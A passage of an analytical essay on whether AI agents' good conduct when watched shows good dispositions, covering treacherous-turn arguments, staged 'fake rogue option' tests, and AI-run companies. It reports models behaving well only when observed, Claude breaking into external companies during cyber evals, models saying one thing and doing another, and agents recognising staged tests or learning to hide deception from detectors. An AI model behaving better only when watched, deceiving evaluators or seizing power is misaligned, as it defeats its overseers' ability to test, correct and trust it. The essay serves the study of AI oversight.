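The misconduct was benign, since the unwatched sales agent recommended the cheaper plan that customers needed. The same problem would arise with a more dangerous goal, because a developer that rewards only the good conduct it can see gives equal reward to a model that always behaves well and one that does so only when watched. Which policy the model learns then depends heavily on its existing traits. A version without the implanted traits mostly didn't develop the gap between watched and unwatched conduct, and neither did the Nemotron models. In a separate test, the behavior didn't extend to self-preservation.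 The experiment therefore shows that ordinary-looking rewards can strengthen conditional obedience, but not that most models have it.

### Why the informative tests are hard to run

The ten tests in the example work only if the agent believes that nobody will respond. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls a staged opportunity to seize power a "fake rogue option" and doubts that people can rely on fooling an AI smarter than they are.

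Even a suspicion by the agent that the setting is fake can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent recognizes the setting as staged and still expects consequences, and that it would judge the setting the same way in every test. Ten good outcomes then favor disposition over deterrence by only about 1.1 to 1. Repeating the test a thousand times barely helps, because an agent that recognized it once will recognize it again. Researchers would need different tests, including some that the agent believed were real.

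Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a further problem in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If a weaker AI falls for a fake opportunity, people learn how that AI behaves, but they still have to guess how a more capable AI that can tell fake opportunities from real ones would behave when given a real one.

The agent must also believe that its victims are real. If it doesn't, even bad conduct is hard to interpret, as Claude's break-ins showed. Claude may have made an honest mistake about its surroundings. The forum post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* suggests that it may instead have reached a convenient belief through motivated reasoning.

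Safe tests also involve small stakes. If the temptation is so slight that even an agent restrained only by consequences would behave well 95% of the time, ten good outcomes favor disposition by only 1.5 to 1. A larger temptation makes the test more informative, but no safe test can offer real control of a country. An agent might be sincerely disposed not to steal a price list and still give way when it could gain vastly more, and ten small tests can't distinguish it from an agent that would hold back however much it could gain.

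*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that two Claude models disclosed the conflict in their tasks in 238 of 240 episodes. Other models said one thing and did another, which the paper attributes to the models and their training, since all of them faced the same tasks and pressure. But a model might also be honest because it expects to be caught. The agents in the study couldn't access their own logs, and the paper proposes giving future agents a log they can edit. If an agent leaves an incriminating entry alone when it believes that deleting it would prevent discovery, that is much better evidence of its disposition than today's tests provide.

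Carlsmith also suggests looking inside the model. Researchers might add noise to its internal calculations to disrupt a pretense, or change its beliefs about the world directly instead of building an elaborate fake world. These methods could reveal things that conduct alone doesn't, though Carlsmith would not count on them to catch every case.

### Would a dangerous AI give itself away?

People who defend the inference often argue that a dangerous AI would fail a lower-stakes test first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign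 it.

This is convincing for a system that misunderstands its instructions, because it has no reason to behave better in early tests than in later ones. It is less convincing for a system restrained by expected consequences, because those consequences would lead it to pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. These methods may well produce better evidence, but relying on them means accepting that good conduct is not enough evidence by itself.

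Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a national dictator. Someone might first make a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and deny him the real job, so his good behavior there proves little about how he would act as the real dictator.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, replies that there will be many Bobs. Successive models will take on larger jobs with real consequences, from an intern's work to a manager's and perhaps a mayor's. A dangerous tendency would have to stay hidden in all of them, even though the same models still made mistakes at other tasks. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak calls the opposing view "anti empirical" because it seems that no evidence from today's systems could change anyone's mind.

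Barak is right that ordinary use should produce some informative cases by accident. If an agent wrongly concludes in one task in a thousand that nobody will find out what it does, a million tasks would include a thousand such cases. At the earlier percentages, an agent restrained only by consequences would misbehave in about 400 of them, and a developer who searched the logs should find some. But a more capable agent would make that mistake less often, so developers would get fewer warnings as the danger grew.

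Critics commenting on Barak's post add that developers could fix every failure they saw and still miss one that appears only when an AI can really take over. Barak accepts that people might explain the warnings away, but thinks they would then have had many chances and missed them all. Carlsmith cautions that if developers respond by training a model against a method of detecting deception, they may teach it to hide deception better. He thinks it safer to use the method only to check whether other training has worked.

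Carlsmith thinks good conduct within reach of the law can be some evidence of conduct beyond it. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had a chance to do it and get away with it. Carlsmith expects predictions about AI to be more reliable when a system gains new options without also gaining new abilities, because new abilities may change how it thinks. That suggests testing each more capable model thoroughly before giving it wider permissions, since an earlier model's good conduct under narrower permissions is weaker evidence than those tests.

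### How much failure can people afford?

People's willingness to use agents is sometimes mistaken for evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Operators let agents spend money and edit databases partly because refunds, backups, insurance and lawsuits make many losses bearable. These protections explain why an operator might accept a risk, but not why the agent usually behaves well. A seizure of power would remove them, even if the agent's reasons for behaving well stayed the same.

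The size of the acceptable risk changes as well. A shop whose agent handles 99% of orders properly can refund the other 1% and still make a profit. But an agent that declined 99% of its chances to seize power would be extremely dangerous. If it had a hundred independent chances, the probability that it would take at least one is:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The disposition favored by 150 to 1 in the earlier example was only this reliable. Even if researchers established that an agent's restraint came from disposition, they would still have to show that the disposition almost never failed. To be 95% confident that it failed less than once in a million chances, they would need about three million independent, realistic tests without a failure. Nobody could run that many realistic tests of whether an agent would try to seize power, so that confidence would have to rest partly on understanding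 how the model works.

### Would owning property stop an AI from turning?

Arbel and colleagues have to answer the treacherous-turn objection because their A-corps, companies run by AI systems, could give a patient and hostile AI the resources it was waiting for. They think A-corps would reduce the danger, but they don't claim that the companies would solve the whole problem.

Their first reply is that the legal system would be able to see an AI gathering resources, so a court could confiscate the assets and close the company. This works if the AI reveals its intentions while the court is still stronger. An AI that obeyed every law until it could resist would give the court no reason to act in time.

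Arbel and colleagues also argue that an AI that can lawfully build up assets and spend them on its goals has less to gain by going rogue. This is a better answer, because it could influence even an AI that cared only about consequences. But humans would own the A-corp and could take its profits. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The salary would have to be worth more to the AI than it expected to gain by seizing power, which becomes harder to ensure as the AI becomes more capable.

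Other A-corps might help too, since companies that profit from trade and order have a reason to stop a rogue. That protection is weaker if many of them run on copies of the same model and share its goals, because they might join the rogue instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object more generally that a plan for superintelligent systems to police one another would get only one real trial. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop tools for monitoring their own subordinate AIs. People could use those tools to monitor the A-corps themselves, even if the A-corps never defended anyone else.

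A-corps would also make good conduct harder to interpret. Today's agents have no money of their own, so fear of losing it cannot explain their restraint. An A-corp would have money at stake in almost everything it did. The more effectively the law put that money at risk, the less the company's obedience would show about how its managers would act if no court could penalize it.
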